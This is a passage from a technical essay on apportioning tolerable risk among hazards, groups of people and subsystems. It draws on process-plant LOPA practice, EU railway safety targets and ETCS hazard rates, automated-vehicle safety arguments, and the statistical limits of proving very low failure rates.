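0.071 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/20 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year,

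or nearly 7 per 100 million hours worked. A better protective system reduced this to 0.45. That is slightly above the limit of 0.4 for a single risk, but in Bulloch's example the engineers had also assessed the operator's other process risks, and the sum was within the company's limit. Adding up the risks thus avoided an unnecessary expense.

Dividing by an actual count of scenarios is more precise than using a fixed fraction, but only if the right scenarios are counted. *Allocation of Risk Tolerance Criteria*, a note from the American consultancy Primatech, recommends dividing the limit for one person by the largest number of scenarios that could kill any one person. If a plant has 1,000 scenarios that could kill somebody, but no more than 100 that could kill any particular worker, the divisor is 100. The count must include scenarios that could kill several people and those that start in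 other parts of the plant.

The limit must also allow for hazards outside the analysis. Baybutt (2013), in *Issues in Developing and Using Risk Tolerance Criteria*, gives the example of a worker's limit of 10⁻³ per year at a plant where ordinary workplace accidents already cause a risk of 0.9 × 10⁻³. This leaves only 10⁻⁴ for process accidents. With 100 scenarios, each may have a frequency of at most 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the limit without the deduction.

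Baybutt calls the scenario counts guesstimates because scenarios have no unique definition. Splitting scenarios doesn't raise the total permitted risk if the analyst recounts them and divides the budget by the new count. But if the list grows from 100 to 200 and the divisor stays at 100, the limits add up to twice the budget.

Limits for groups of people are harder to divide because, as Primatech points out, F-N curves are cumulative. HSE's line allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, and accidents with 20 or more once in 2,000 years. If accidents with 20 or more deaths use their full limit, accidents with 10 to 19 deaths are allowed only once in 2,000 years. Stanley and colleagues take their targets directly from such a line, so their tenfold reduction has to allow for both larger accidents and other accidents of the same size.

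Stanley and colleagues say this tenfold reduction is the industry's usual reserve. It assumes that each site has about ten similar major accident scenarios, which they admit will often be wrong. If a depot had 30 tanks like the one in the worked case, each at its target, the total risk would be 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year. This is three times the intended level, although still below HSE's upper limit of 10⁻³.

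Adding up the risks of all scenarios across the site removes the need to guess how many there are. Baybutt argues that only the total for the whole facility has real meaning, not the limits for single scenarios by themselves. The sum should cover every process and mode of operation, including start-up and shutdown. However, a site total could leave one group of workers with most of the risk, so Baybutt also recommends dividing the total among the people exposed.

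It isn't always obvious who is most exposed. In an example from Stanley and colleagues, an explosion would kill six operators and four maintenance technicians. The site has 30 operators but only eight technicians. If the explosion happens once in 100,000 years, the yearly risks of death are

operator: 6/30 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁶

technician: 4/8 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Each technician's risk from this explosion is two and a half times each operator's, although the explosion would kill more operators than technicians. The operators may still have the higher total risk if they face more hazards elsewhere on the site.

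Errors in the scenario estimates carry over into the site-wide sum. LOPA uses deliberately cautious rules, as AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* notes, so the sum may be too high. It may also be far too low, because analysts can miss causes or overrate safeguards. Baybutt puts the overall uncertainty of a risk estimate at a factor of at least 200, which is much more than the usual tenfold reserve. On a logarithmic scale, it is also most of the factor of 1,000 between intolerable and broadly acceptable risk for workers. A total slightly below its limit is therefore weak evidence that the site is within its budget.

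### Dividing by cost

None of these methods accounts for the cost of reducing each hazard. Bulloch calculated how much ICI had spent on past safety measures for each life they could be expected to save. The results ranged from tens of thousands of pounds to hundreds of millions, a ten-thousandfold difference. Bulloch concluded that the company should spend its money where each pound improved safety most.

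With a fixed total, this principle determines the shares. Suppose that reducing the frequency fᵢ of hazard i by 1 per cent always costs 0.01aᵢ, however low the frequency already is. Reducing it from a starting value sᵢ to fᵢ then costs

aᵢ ln(sᵢ/fᵢ).

The company wants the lowest total cost at which the frequencies add up to the limit F. At any point, a small further reduction in fᵢ costs aᵢ/fᵢ per unit of frequency. If this were higher for one hazard than for another, the company could relax the expensive hazard, tighten the cheap one by the same amount and save money without changing the total. At the lowest cost, aᵢ/fᵢ must therefore be equal for all hazards, which gives

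fᵢ = F × aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ).

The shares are proportional to the costs. For a total of 10⁻⁴ per year and three hazards with costs of 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁵.

The saving can be small. If all three hazards start at 10⁻² per year, these shares cost 55 units and equal shares cost 57, less than 4 per cent more. The saving would be larger if the costs differed more. For a plant with moderate differences in cost, equal shares may be worth the extra expense because nobody has to estimate the costs or argue about them.

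The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **Smooth costs.** Real safeguards come in steps. A company that needs slightly more than a SIL 1 system can provide has to pay for SIL 2.
- **Separate safeguards.** Moving a control room away from the tanks protects its staff from several hazards at once, so its cost does not belong to any one of them.
- **Equal severity.** If an accident from hazard i kills nᵢ people and the limit is on deaths, fᵢ should be proportional to aᵢ/nᵢ.
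- **Room for reduction.** If the third hazard starts at only 4 × 10⁻⁵, it cannot use its full share. The other two then divide the remaining 6 × 10⁻⁵ in the ratio 1 to 3.
- **Honest estimates.** A team that exaggerates its costs gets a larger share and an easier job.

The rule also takes no account of who is at risk. If the third hazard threatens only the neighbours, they bear 60 per cent of the total risk because protecting them is expensive. A limit on the risk to each person would have to be set first, and the cost-based rule could then divide the total among the hazards within that limit.

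### When the budget becomes a licence

Even when risk is below the upper limit, British law requires companies to reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means taking further measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Companies therefore cannot treat the limit as permission to use all of it, which is a common worry about risk budgets. Under the Buncefield guidance, the analyst checks whether the risk is ALARP even after the scenario has met its target.

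Suppose that, for the three hazards above, the unit of cost is £200 a year and each accident would kill ten people. Reducing the first hazard by another 1 per cent from its share of 10⁻⁵ would cost £2 a year and prevent 10⁻⁷ accidents a year. That is £20 million per accident prevented, or £2 million per life saved. The other two hazards have the same cost per life saved at their shares.

If spending becomes grossly disproportionate only above £10 million per life, the company must keep reducing each hazard's frequency until it is a fifth of its share. The frequencies are then 2 × 10⁻⁶, 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which total 2 × 10⁻⁵. A company that stopped at a total of 10⁻⁴ would be within its budget but would have failed in its duty. The hazards still divide the total in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6, but the value of preventing a death now determines the total.

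The duty to reduce risk also restricts how a company can use an unused share of its risk budget. If a cheap new valve halves the frequency of one hazard, a company that only has to meet a total limit can let another hazard become more frequent. Under the duty, it may not drop a reasonable safeguard elsewhere just because total risk is below the limit.

Stanley and colleagues say that people often lose sight of ALARP during LOPA. They suggest that new sites aim for the broadly acceptable level, while existing sites may use a target ten times higher and then look for further improvements. These can include training and better control of maintenance work, which LOPA does not credit.

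A fixed limit can also lead a company to spend too much on one hazard. Gibson objected to meeting a target whatever the cost, because the money might save more lives if spent on other hazards. He proposed choosing the option with the lowest combined cost of accidents and prevention, and accepting a risk above the target until a practicable solution appeared. This approach makes good use of a safety budget, but it could leave a few workers at high risk because protecting them is expensive. The British upper limit on the risk to one person exists to prevent this.

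## Dividing by group of people and by subsystem: railways

European railways have separate limits for different groups of people that trains can harm, such as passengers and trespassers. Signalling engineers also divide the limit for a single hazard between equipment on the train and equipment beside the track.

### A limit for each group

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 April 2012* (2012) set common safety targets for passengers, employees, level-crossing users, trespassers and "others", such as someone on a platform who is not travelling. A further target covers all five groups together, as society as a whole. Each target is a number of deaths per distance trains run, and a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death.

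Each country also has a national reference value for each group of people, based on its accident data for 2004 to 2009. This value is the most harm the country may tolerate in that group, unless the common target is lower.

Britain kept this system in its own law after leaving the EU. The latest results, for 2024, are in *Common Safety Indicators* (2026) by the Office of Rail and Road, the British rail regulator. All figures in the table are deaths per billion train-kilometres. The figures for passengers include only passenger trains.

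| Group | EU common target | British reference value | British average, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 170 | 2.73 | 2.24 |
| Employees | 77.9 | 5.17 | 2.05 |
| Level-crossing users | 710 | 23.5 | 8.31 |
| Trespassers | 2,050 | 84.5 | 10.88 |
| Others | 14.5 | 7.00 | 7.83 |
| Society as a whole | 2,590 | 120 | 29.44 |

Each common target equals the highest national reference value in the EU. For example, the passenger target is the value for Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and the trespasser target is Lithuania's. Any country that meets its own reference value therefore also meets the corresponding common target.

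The common targets for the groups also don't add up to the target for society. Even without passengers, they come to about 2,850, more than the societal target of 2,590, because they reflect the records of different countries. Britain's own values come closer, adding up to at most 123 compared with a total of 120.

### How Britain did in 2024

The regulator compares each reference value with the result for the latest year and with a weighted average of the last five years. A group passes if either figure is within the reference value. If both exceed it, the group still passes if the average is no more than 20 per cent over.

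If the average is higher than that, the regulator checks whether the worst single accident of the five years was more severe than any accident in the data used to set the reference value. If so, the regulator leaves that accident out and recalculates the average. After that, the outcome depends on whether the group also failed in recent years and whether significant accidents have become more frequent.

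Leaving out the worst accident stops one disaster from dominating a five-year average, but rare disasters make up a large part of the risk to railway passengers. In February 2023, an accident in Greece killed 57 people. The calculation could leave out an accident of that size if no other accident in the reference period were as severe.

In Britain, every group passed for 2024. Harm to "others" was above the limit in both the latest year (11.64) and the average (7.83), but the average was within the tolerance of 8.4. Passengers have a second limit, measured per passenger-kilometre, which Britain exceeded in both the latest year and the average. Britain still passed for passengers because a country needs to meet only one of the two passenger limits.

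A single limit for society would not have revealed the problem with "others", because total harm was only a quarter of that limit. Harm to this group could have risen from 7.83 to about 98, more than twelvefold, before the total reached the limit of 120.

### Limits that copy the past

When the Commission set the targets, trespassers accounted for 60 per cent of railway deaths, level-crossing users for 29 per cent, and passengers, employees and others for the remaining 11 per cent. Limits based on past accidents preserve this distribution. Britain's limit for trespassers is 70 per cent of its limit for society and 16 times its limit for employees. These ratios follow from who died between 2004 and 2009, so nobody had to argue that they were right.

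The countries with the worst records received the most lenient limits. Romania's limit allows 62 times as much harm to passengers per train-kilometre as Britain's. Lithuania's limit for trespassers is 129 times that of the Netherlands.

Where a railway has become safer, the old limit now allows safety to worsen considerably. For example, harm to British trespassers could rise almost eightfold before it exceeded the reference value. The limits have not changed to reflect such improvements. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025), which covers 25 EU countries and Norway, was the fourteenth assessment to use the 2012 targets.

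This approach spares governments a dispute about how much risk each group should bear, and they can still use the values to detect when safety deteriorates. However, these advantages do not make the values a fair division of risk.

A limit for a group is also a poor guide to the risk to any one member. Suppose a railway runs 500 million train-kilometres a year and has a limit for employees of 5 deaths per billion train-kilometres, which permits 2.5 deaths a year. If 50,000 employees share the risk equally, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. If only the 5,000 who work near moving trains share it, each of them has a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. Protecting them also requires a limit on the risk to each person.

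### When a lower total hides a transfer of risk

Makers of automated cars can't simply copy an old distribution of harm, because the cars will have different accidents from human drivers. Warg and colleagues object to letting children's deaths fill a limit on deaths, even if the total is well below that for human drivers. They therefore regard the choice of incident types and their shares as partly an ethical decision.

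Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, develop the same objection. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, the cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Koopman and Widen list road workers, older people, people with disabilities and people with darker skin among the groups that might bear more of the risk. They also argue that releasing automated cars early transfers risk from future road users to present ones.

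The German ethics commission demanded a positive risk balance, but in Koopman and Widen's account it also rejected any calculation that trades one life for another in an unavoidable crash. A car may not sacrifice a bystander to save several people inside it. The commission did accept that reducing the total number of innocent people harmed might sometimes be justifiable.

Applied literally to risk budgets, the rule would forbid almost any automated car, because even a car that halves the number of deaths will kill some people who would have survived among human drivers. But the same commission was willing to license such cars if they reduced harm overall. The two positions are compatible if the rule against offsetting applies to what a car does in a crash, when the people about to die can be identified, and the risk balance applies to licensing, when they can't be. Dividing a budget among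 groups falls between these cases, because the planner doesn't know which child will die but knows how many of the victims are likely to be children.

Koopman and Widen suggest that once a car predicts it will hurt someone, it should not make any manoeuvre that endangers people who were not already in danger. For example, it should not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this rule will sometimes lead to more deaths, but they consider it defensible while nobody agrees on what the best outcome would be.

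### What separate limits protect and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to hold harm to each group at or below its present level. The following figures are invented.

| Deaths in 10 billion hours | Car occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Design A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Design B | 45 | 30 | 75 |

With a limit only on the total, the manufacturer would choose design A, which kills ten more pedestrians than human drivers do. Separate limits rule out A and leave design B. With B, ten fewer pedestrians but 25 more car occupants die than with A, so 15 more people die overall. If B did not exist and the manufacturer withheld A, people would keep driving themselves, and 40 more would die than with A.

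There is still a good case for the separate limit, because pedestrians did not choose the extra risk and get little benefit from the car. The limit also gives the manufacturer a reason to look for a third design, perhaps one like A that drives more slowly in towns. The case is weakest when no such design is available and the total benefit is very large. A tolerance like the railways' 20 per cent would soften the trade-off, but design A would still fail because it kills a third more pedestrians than human drivers do.

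Koopman and Widen mention a stricter proposal from a 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles. The report recommends that no category of road user face more harm than before, and that automated cars drive in ways that correct existing inequalities. Under that proposal, holding pedestrian deaths at 30 would not be enough if pedestrians already bore an unfair share of the harm.

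A car can also meet a limit for pedestrians while shifting risk from adults to children, so fairness seems to require ever finer groups. But finer groups weaken the evidence that each limit is met. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fewer than 10 deaths in a billion hours, its maker needs about 300 million hours without a death. If ten groups each have a tenth of that limit, the maker needs about 3 billion hours without a death in any of them.

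British railways already have this difficulty with the group called "others". At roughly 550 million train-kilometres a year, the limit of 7 per billion permits about four deaths a year, and the 2024 result corresponds to about six. Even if the true risk were exactly at the limit, chance alone would produce six or more deaths in about one year in five. With five such groups, at least one would have a result that bad in about two years out of three. A tolerance is therefore sensible, although it delays the discovery of a real increase.

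Someone also has to decide which group each victim belongs to. If the regulator counted one victim a year as a trespasser instead of as one of the "others", the average for "others" would fall to about 6, within its limit. The trespasser figure would rise to about 13, far below its limit of 84.5.

An acceptable total risk can hide a harmful subsystem, just as it can hide harm to a group of people. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Suppose a manufacturer fits a car with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and with an automated driving feature that causes some. The car may be safer than the average car on the road but safer still with the automated driving feature switched off. Separate limits for each subsystem make a harmful one easier to notice.

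### One hazard, three shares

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the EU's common signalling system. Trackside equipment sends each train limits on how far and how fast it may go, by radio or through balises, which are transponders fixed between the rails. A computer on the train displays these limits to the driver and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds them.

*Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2009), by UNISIG, a group of signalling companies that includes Siemens and Alstom, defines a single core hazard, in which the train exceeds the safe speed or distance that ETCS has received. The tolerable hazard rate, the railway term for the highest accepted frequency of a hazard, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for each train, or once in 500 million hours. The railways chose this figure by considering the hazard's effect on a passenger, and the safety authorities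 of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom approved it.

UNISIG sorted the events that could cause the hazard into three types and gave each a third of the limit. The specifications required an equal split between train and track. Since the transmission functions run on equipment either on the train or at the track, each side received half of the transmission share. The table gives the result in units of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

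| Function | Share | Part for on-board equipment | Part for trackside equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board functions | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |
| Trackside functions | 0.67 | – | 0.67 |
| Transmission | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The thirds are a starting point and do not mean that the three functions are equally hard to make safe. In UNISIG's method, engineers start with a simple division, test whether it is feasible using a reference journey that fixes how often each part has to do its job, and may then adjust the shares (UNISIG, 2016). As in aviation, fixed shares let suppliers work separately.

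UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), the newer edition, sets separate limits of 10⁻⁹ for on-board and trackside equipment and no longer states the combined figure. It allows a less strict trackside limit if a risk assessment shows that this is safe enough for the line. On-board equipment must always meet its limit, since a train may run on any compatible line in Europe.

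The method considers only harm to passengers on the train. UNISIG leaves the risk to staff and neighbours to national analyses. The strict limit on the core hazard is therefore based on only one of the five groups in the common targets, and that group accounts for a small share of the deaths.

Some limits within the transmission share look far too lenient. The train's equipment may fail to detect a group of balises at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times the on-board part of that share. This is possible because most groups are linked, meaning that the train knows where to expect the next one and reacts if it is missing. UNISIG assumes that only 1 in 1,000 groups on high-speed lines is unlinked. If a detection failure is dangerous only when the first group the train misses is unlinked, the rate of the hazard is roughly

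10⁻⁷ × 1/1,000 = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which fits within the share. UNISIG's full analysis includes more factors, but this simple version shows how much depends on the reference journey. On a line with ten times as many unlinked groups, the same equipment would contribute 10⁻⁹ per hour, more than the whole transmission share. UNISIG warns that lines where ETCS supervises the train only in part may differ this much and need their own analysis. It also says that there is no simple relationship between its figures for equipment and the safety a railway achieves.

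### The same hazards in Germany and Britain

Before the EU adopted harmonised values, countries set very different limits for the same signalling hazards. The *Justification Report for the Safety Requirements and Requirements to Safety Analysis* (2005), by the EEIG ERTMS Users Group, an organisation of European railways, gives a German and a British example.

For a pilot line, the German railway started from a tolerable risk to each passenger of 0.23 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from ETCS. It used 70 per cent of this because the line did not need every function, and kept a tenth of the result for random failures and handling errors. It then divided that equally among 13 hazards:

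0.23 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.7 × 0.1 / 13 ≈ 1.24 × 10⁻¹² deaths per passenger-hour.

The railway turned this into a limit for a hazard by dividing it by the fraction of passengers who would die. It assumed that 1 in 100 would die in most accidents at 200 km/h, which gives a limit of 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ hazards per hour.

| Hazard | German limit per hour (at 200 km/h) | British limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Train receives permission to move when it should not | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
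| Permission not withdrawn in time when there is danger | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Speed limit at track works not enforced | 1.61 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ |

Britain chose 10⁻⁹ for the first hazard as the highest level of safety it could realistically attain. For the second, it planned to keep warning drivers by voice radio rather than rely on ETCS alone. A stricter limit would also have made the radio network much more expensive. The limit of 10⁻⁴ therefore reflects what Britain needed from ETCS, given its other safeguards. It doesn't mean that Britain tolerated the resulting accident 800,000 times as often as Germany.

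Germany set such a strict limit for track works because it assumed that 77 per cent of those exposed would die. Britain noted that the hazard affected only track workers. A share is hard to interpret without knowing who is at risk and what other protection they have.

### Failures with a common cause

When engineers add up hazards, they have to avoid counting the same cause more than once. In the German project, a few causes had a major influence on several hazards. Suppose a mistake in entering a train's data happens at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and can trigger five hazards, but leads to at most one accident. If engineers count it in full under each hazard, it uses up 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour of the budget instead of 10⁻¹⁰.

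The users group reported that correcting for such repeats and looking more closely at operating conditions and at how often a hazard leads to an accident could together relax the requirements by a factor of up to ten. It regarded only the total risk to passengers as fixed, so the shares could change once engineers understood the design.

Common causes have the opposite effect where safety depends on two things failing together. UNISIG requires at least two balises in any group whose loss could be dangerous. Each balise may be undetectable at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the time. If the two fail independently, the probability that a train finds both undetectable is

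(2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

But suppose that 1 in 20 failures affects both balises. The probability is then about

2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1/20 = 10⁻⁶,

which is 2,500 times higher. Both balises are still as reliable as the rules require, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

Equipment dragging beneath a train could destroy both balises at once. UNISIG excludes this from the tolerable hazard rate because the cause lies outside ETCS. The exclusion makes sense for judging a supplier's product, but the railway still has to account for the risk elsewhere.

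For temporary speed restrictions, UNISIG requires at least two groups of balises. If their failures are fully independent, a broken group can go unrepaired for much longer than such a restriction normally lasts. UNISIG asks the railway to check whether the failures could be dependent before relying on this.

A single fault in trackside equipment can also affect several trains. If a faulty control centre sends wrong permissions to 15 trains at once, the average rate per train may be the same as for 15 separate on-board faults, but rescue services may have to deal with several accidents at the same time.

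Koopman and Widen describe the same problem in fleets of automated cars that share one computer driver. A faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, and a power cut that disables traffic lights could confuse hundreds of cars at once. Forecasts that assume cars fail independently would miss such events. A good record over many hours would give little reassurance, because the shared fault might not have appeared yet.

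UNISIG leaves deliberate attacks on the radio link out of its numbers because nobody can estimate how often they will happen. It relies instead on cryptographic codes and on railways keeping the keys secret.

### European design targets

A 2015 amendment to Regulation 402/2013, the EU's regulation on railway risk assessment, set harmonised design targets for failures of a technical system's functions. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, it may happen at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷. A company that meets the target does not have to reduce that risk further. As with aircraft, these limits apply to each function separately, so the permitted total grows with the number of functions.

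UNISIG applies an extended version of the regulation's criterion to a second ETCS hazard, in which the system misleads the driver while not supervising the train's speed and distance. It assigns the whole limit to the on-board equipment because it considers the trackside contribution negligible. It then derives more than 30 limits for particular errors, such as 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the display showing a false speed and 10⁻⁴ per hour for the display failing to give a warning.

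These limits can be far above 10⁻⁹ partly because an attentive driver may notice the error. UNISIG assumes that drivers miss an obvious contradiction 1 time in 100 and a less obvious one 1 time in 10. It calls its figures for drivers a compromise between national views. If drivers missed obvious contradictions 1 time in 10, every limit based on the 1-in-100 figure would be ten times too high.

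## Showing that each share is kept

Dividing a limit into shares makes safety harder to prove, because a lower rate takes longer to confirm. Suppose events happen independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n hours without an event, an analyst can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below

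3/n per hour.

ISO 21448 contains an example that sets the length of a test in this way, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. As with separate limits for groups of people, showing that a share equal to a tenth of the limit is kept takes ten times as many test hours as showing that the whole limit is kept.

| Rate to be shown, per hour | Hours needed without an event | Time for 1,000 cars driving day and night |
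|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340 years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 3,400 years |

The same hours count towards every incident type, so the tests can run together. But suppose ten types have equal shares of a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. After 30 million hours without any incident, the manufacturer has shown that the total rate is below 10⁻⁷. It has shown only the same bound for each type, which is ten times the type's share. Showing that every share is kept would take 300 million hours without any incident, which would also show that the total is below 10⁻⁸.

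A system that keeps to its shares may still fail such a test. If the true rate for one type is half its share, the chance of completing the required hours without an event is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent. With ten such types, the chance that none has an event is about 1 in 3 million. The manufacturer can allow for events by testing for longer. The upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n after one event in n hours and 6.3/n after two.

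### The limits of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic argument that testing alone cannot show such low rates. They considered a system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours before a failure. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Tests of systems this expensive rarely use more than ten copies.

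Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli fitted trends to data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. If the trends continued, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years at ten runs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. The bugs that remain rarely cause failures, so removing each one helps less. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

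They also worked out that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for t hours without failure, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. Such an observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing to give the program an even chance of running for another billion. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the program has that chance before the test starts.

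### Other kinds of evidence

That prior belief could come from the developer's record. If a development method has met its reliability target in all of n earlier projects, and the observer had no opinion at the start, the probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes this is 21/22, which leaves a 1 in 22 chance that the next product will miss its target. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones. A long test without failures increases confidence, but not dramatically.

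Process standards prescribe how to develop the software. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends more rigorous methods for higher integrity levels. At the highest level, it also highly recommends statistical testing. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that the standard also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

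Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the debate nearly 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found it astonishing that engineers still disagreed about what reliability they could claim from following IEC 61508. They argue that good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, which is different from evidence that it fails at a certain rate. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, but expects a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour if it has one. The expected rate is then 10⁻⁶ per hour, far above 10⁻⁹.

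Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that there is a single numerical limit to what anyone can prove. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but it can still be doubtful whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that judges each result is correct. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail in at most 1 in 10 million demands, and the limit for a reactor proposed for Britain two decades later was 1 in a billion.

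In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing before use cannot show a low enough failure rate for aircraft systems, but questions whether the software must be that reliable. A software failure need not hurt anyone if something else can prevent the accident. Engineers can build in that protection through redundancy, for example with three separately written programs that vote on each answer. If each program fails independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together in about 3 of every 10¹² runs.

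The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version. Testing can easily miss joint failures. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours on average, a test lasting 100 years has a 92 per cent chance of finding no joint failure.

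### Working backwards from a share

BMW's framework for its first Level 3 system, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over when asked, relies heavily on structure. Engineers work backwards from a scenario's injury budget to how often the car may react wrongly, as in the earlier example of cars cutting in. This also makes the share easier to test. Suppose a scenario has a share of 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour and occurs once in 100 hours. Half of all wrong reactions lead to a collision, and 1 collision in 50 injures someone. The car may then react wrongly with a probability of at most

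10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02) = 10⁻⁴.

Proving directly on the road that the share is kept would take 300 million hours of driving without an injury. On a test track, 30,000 staged encounters without a wrong reaction would be enough. The track requires less testing because the scenario rate and the probabilities of collision and injury are treated as known. If all three were twice as high as assumed, the injury rate would be eight times the share.

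Werling and colleagues describe three ways to deal with a scenario. Engineers can accept the risk if it is tiny even when the car does nothing. In their example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle in front at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and 1 collision in 10 causes a severe injury. That gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, less than half a per cent of the total budget. Engineers can also change the product, for example by leaving out automatic lane changes if the sensors could never make them safe enough. Otherwise they set a safety requirement and design the car to meet it.

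One scenario that needs a requirement is a partly blocked lane, in which the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between lanes. This happens about once in 50 hours, always causes a collision if the car fails to react, and kills someone in 1 collision out of 10. With a share of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car may fail to react at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of the time. Werling and colleagues estimate that showing this directly would take about 2 million successful trials, more than anyone could stage or find in traffic.

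### Three sensors that vote

BMW's solution is to have radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each decide separately whether to brake. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of them call for it. In a simplified example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues add 1 to the number of misses and 2 to the number of encounters, so that a sensor with no misses doesn't count as perfect. The estimated failure probabilities are then p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

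p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, roughly a hundred times as much data. If none of the three sensors missed anything in about 2,450 encounters, the same formula would give a lower estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the figure required for the blocked lane.

These results assume that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues support the assumption by using sensors that work on different physical principles and by training each sensor's neural network on separate data. But if, in 1 encounter out of 10,000, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van in a way that made two sensors fail at once, the failure probability would be about ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would have a 90 per cent chance of including no such case. Ruling out joint failures by testing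 would take about as much data as testing the whole system. The hundredfold reduction in test data therefore depends on the engineers' reasons for believing that the sensors fail independently, because the 1,000 encounters can barely check that belief.

### Comparing the sum with the total

BMW estimates the risk with a simulation that includes conditions affecting several parts of the system at once. At higher speeds, for example, all three sensors detect the blocked lane later and the car needs more distance to stop.

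Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters with a blocked lane. They drew the car's speed, the position of the stopped vehicle and the sensors' errors from distributions fitted to data. The average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The limit for all scenarios together, taken from BMW's human baseline, was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With these illustrative figures, the risk from this one scenario was more than seven times the entire budget.

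The simulation also helped the engineers find a remedy. Most of the risk came from high speed, and more accurate braking would have made little difference. Making the sensors react sooner would have caused more false braking, which is a risk in every other scenario. Lowering the top speed would have made the system much less useful. The engineers noticed that lanes were usually blocked because traffic in the next lane had stopped, so they limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic in the next lane, which brought the risk within the total.

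BMW's criterion for release is that the sum over all scenarios stays within the total. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* points out that the example in ISO 21448 omits this step. The example derives a limit for one hazardous behaviour as if nothing else could cause the same harm. BMW's sum leaves out programming mistakes and hardware faults, which the engineers control separately under ISO 26262, so a sum just below the total leaves almost no room for them.

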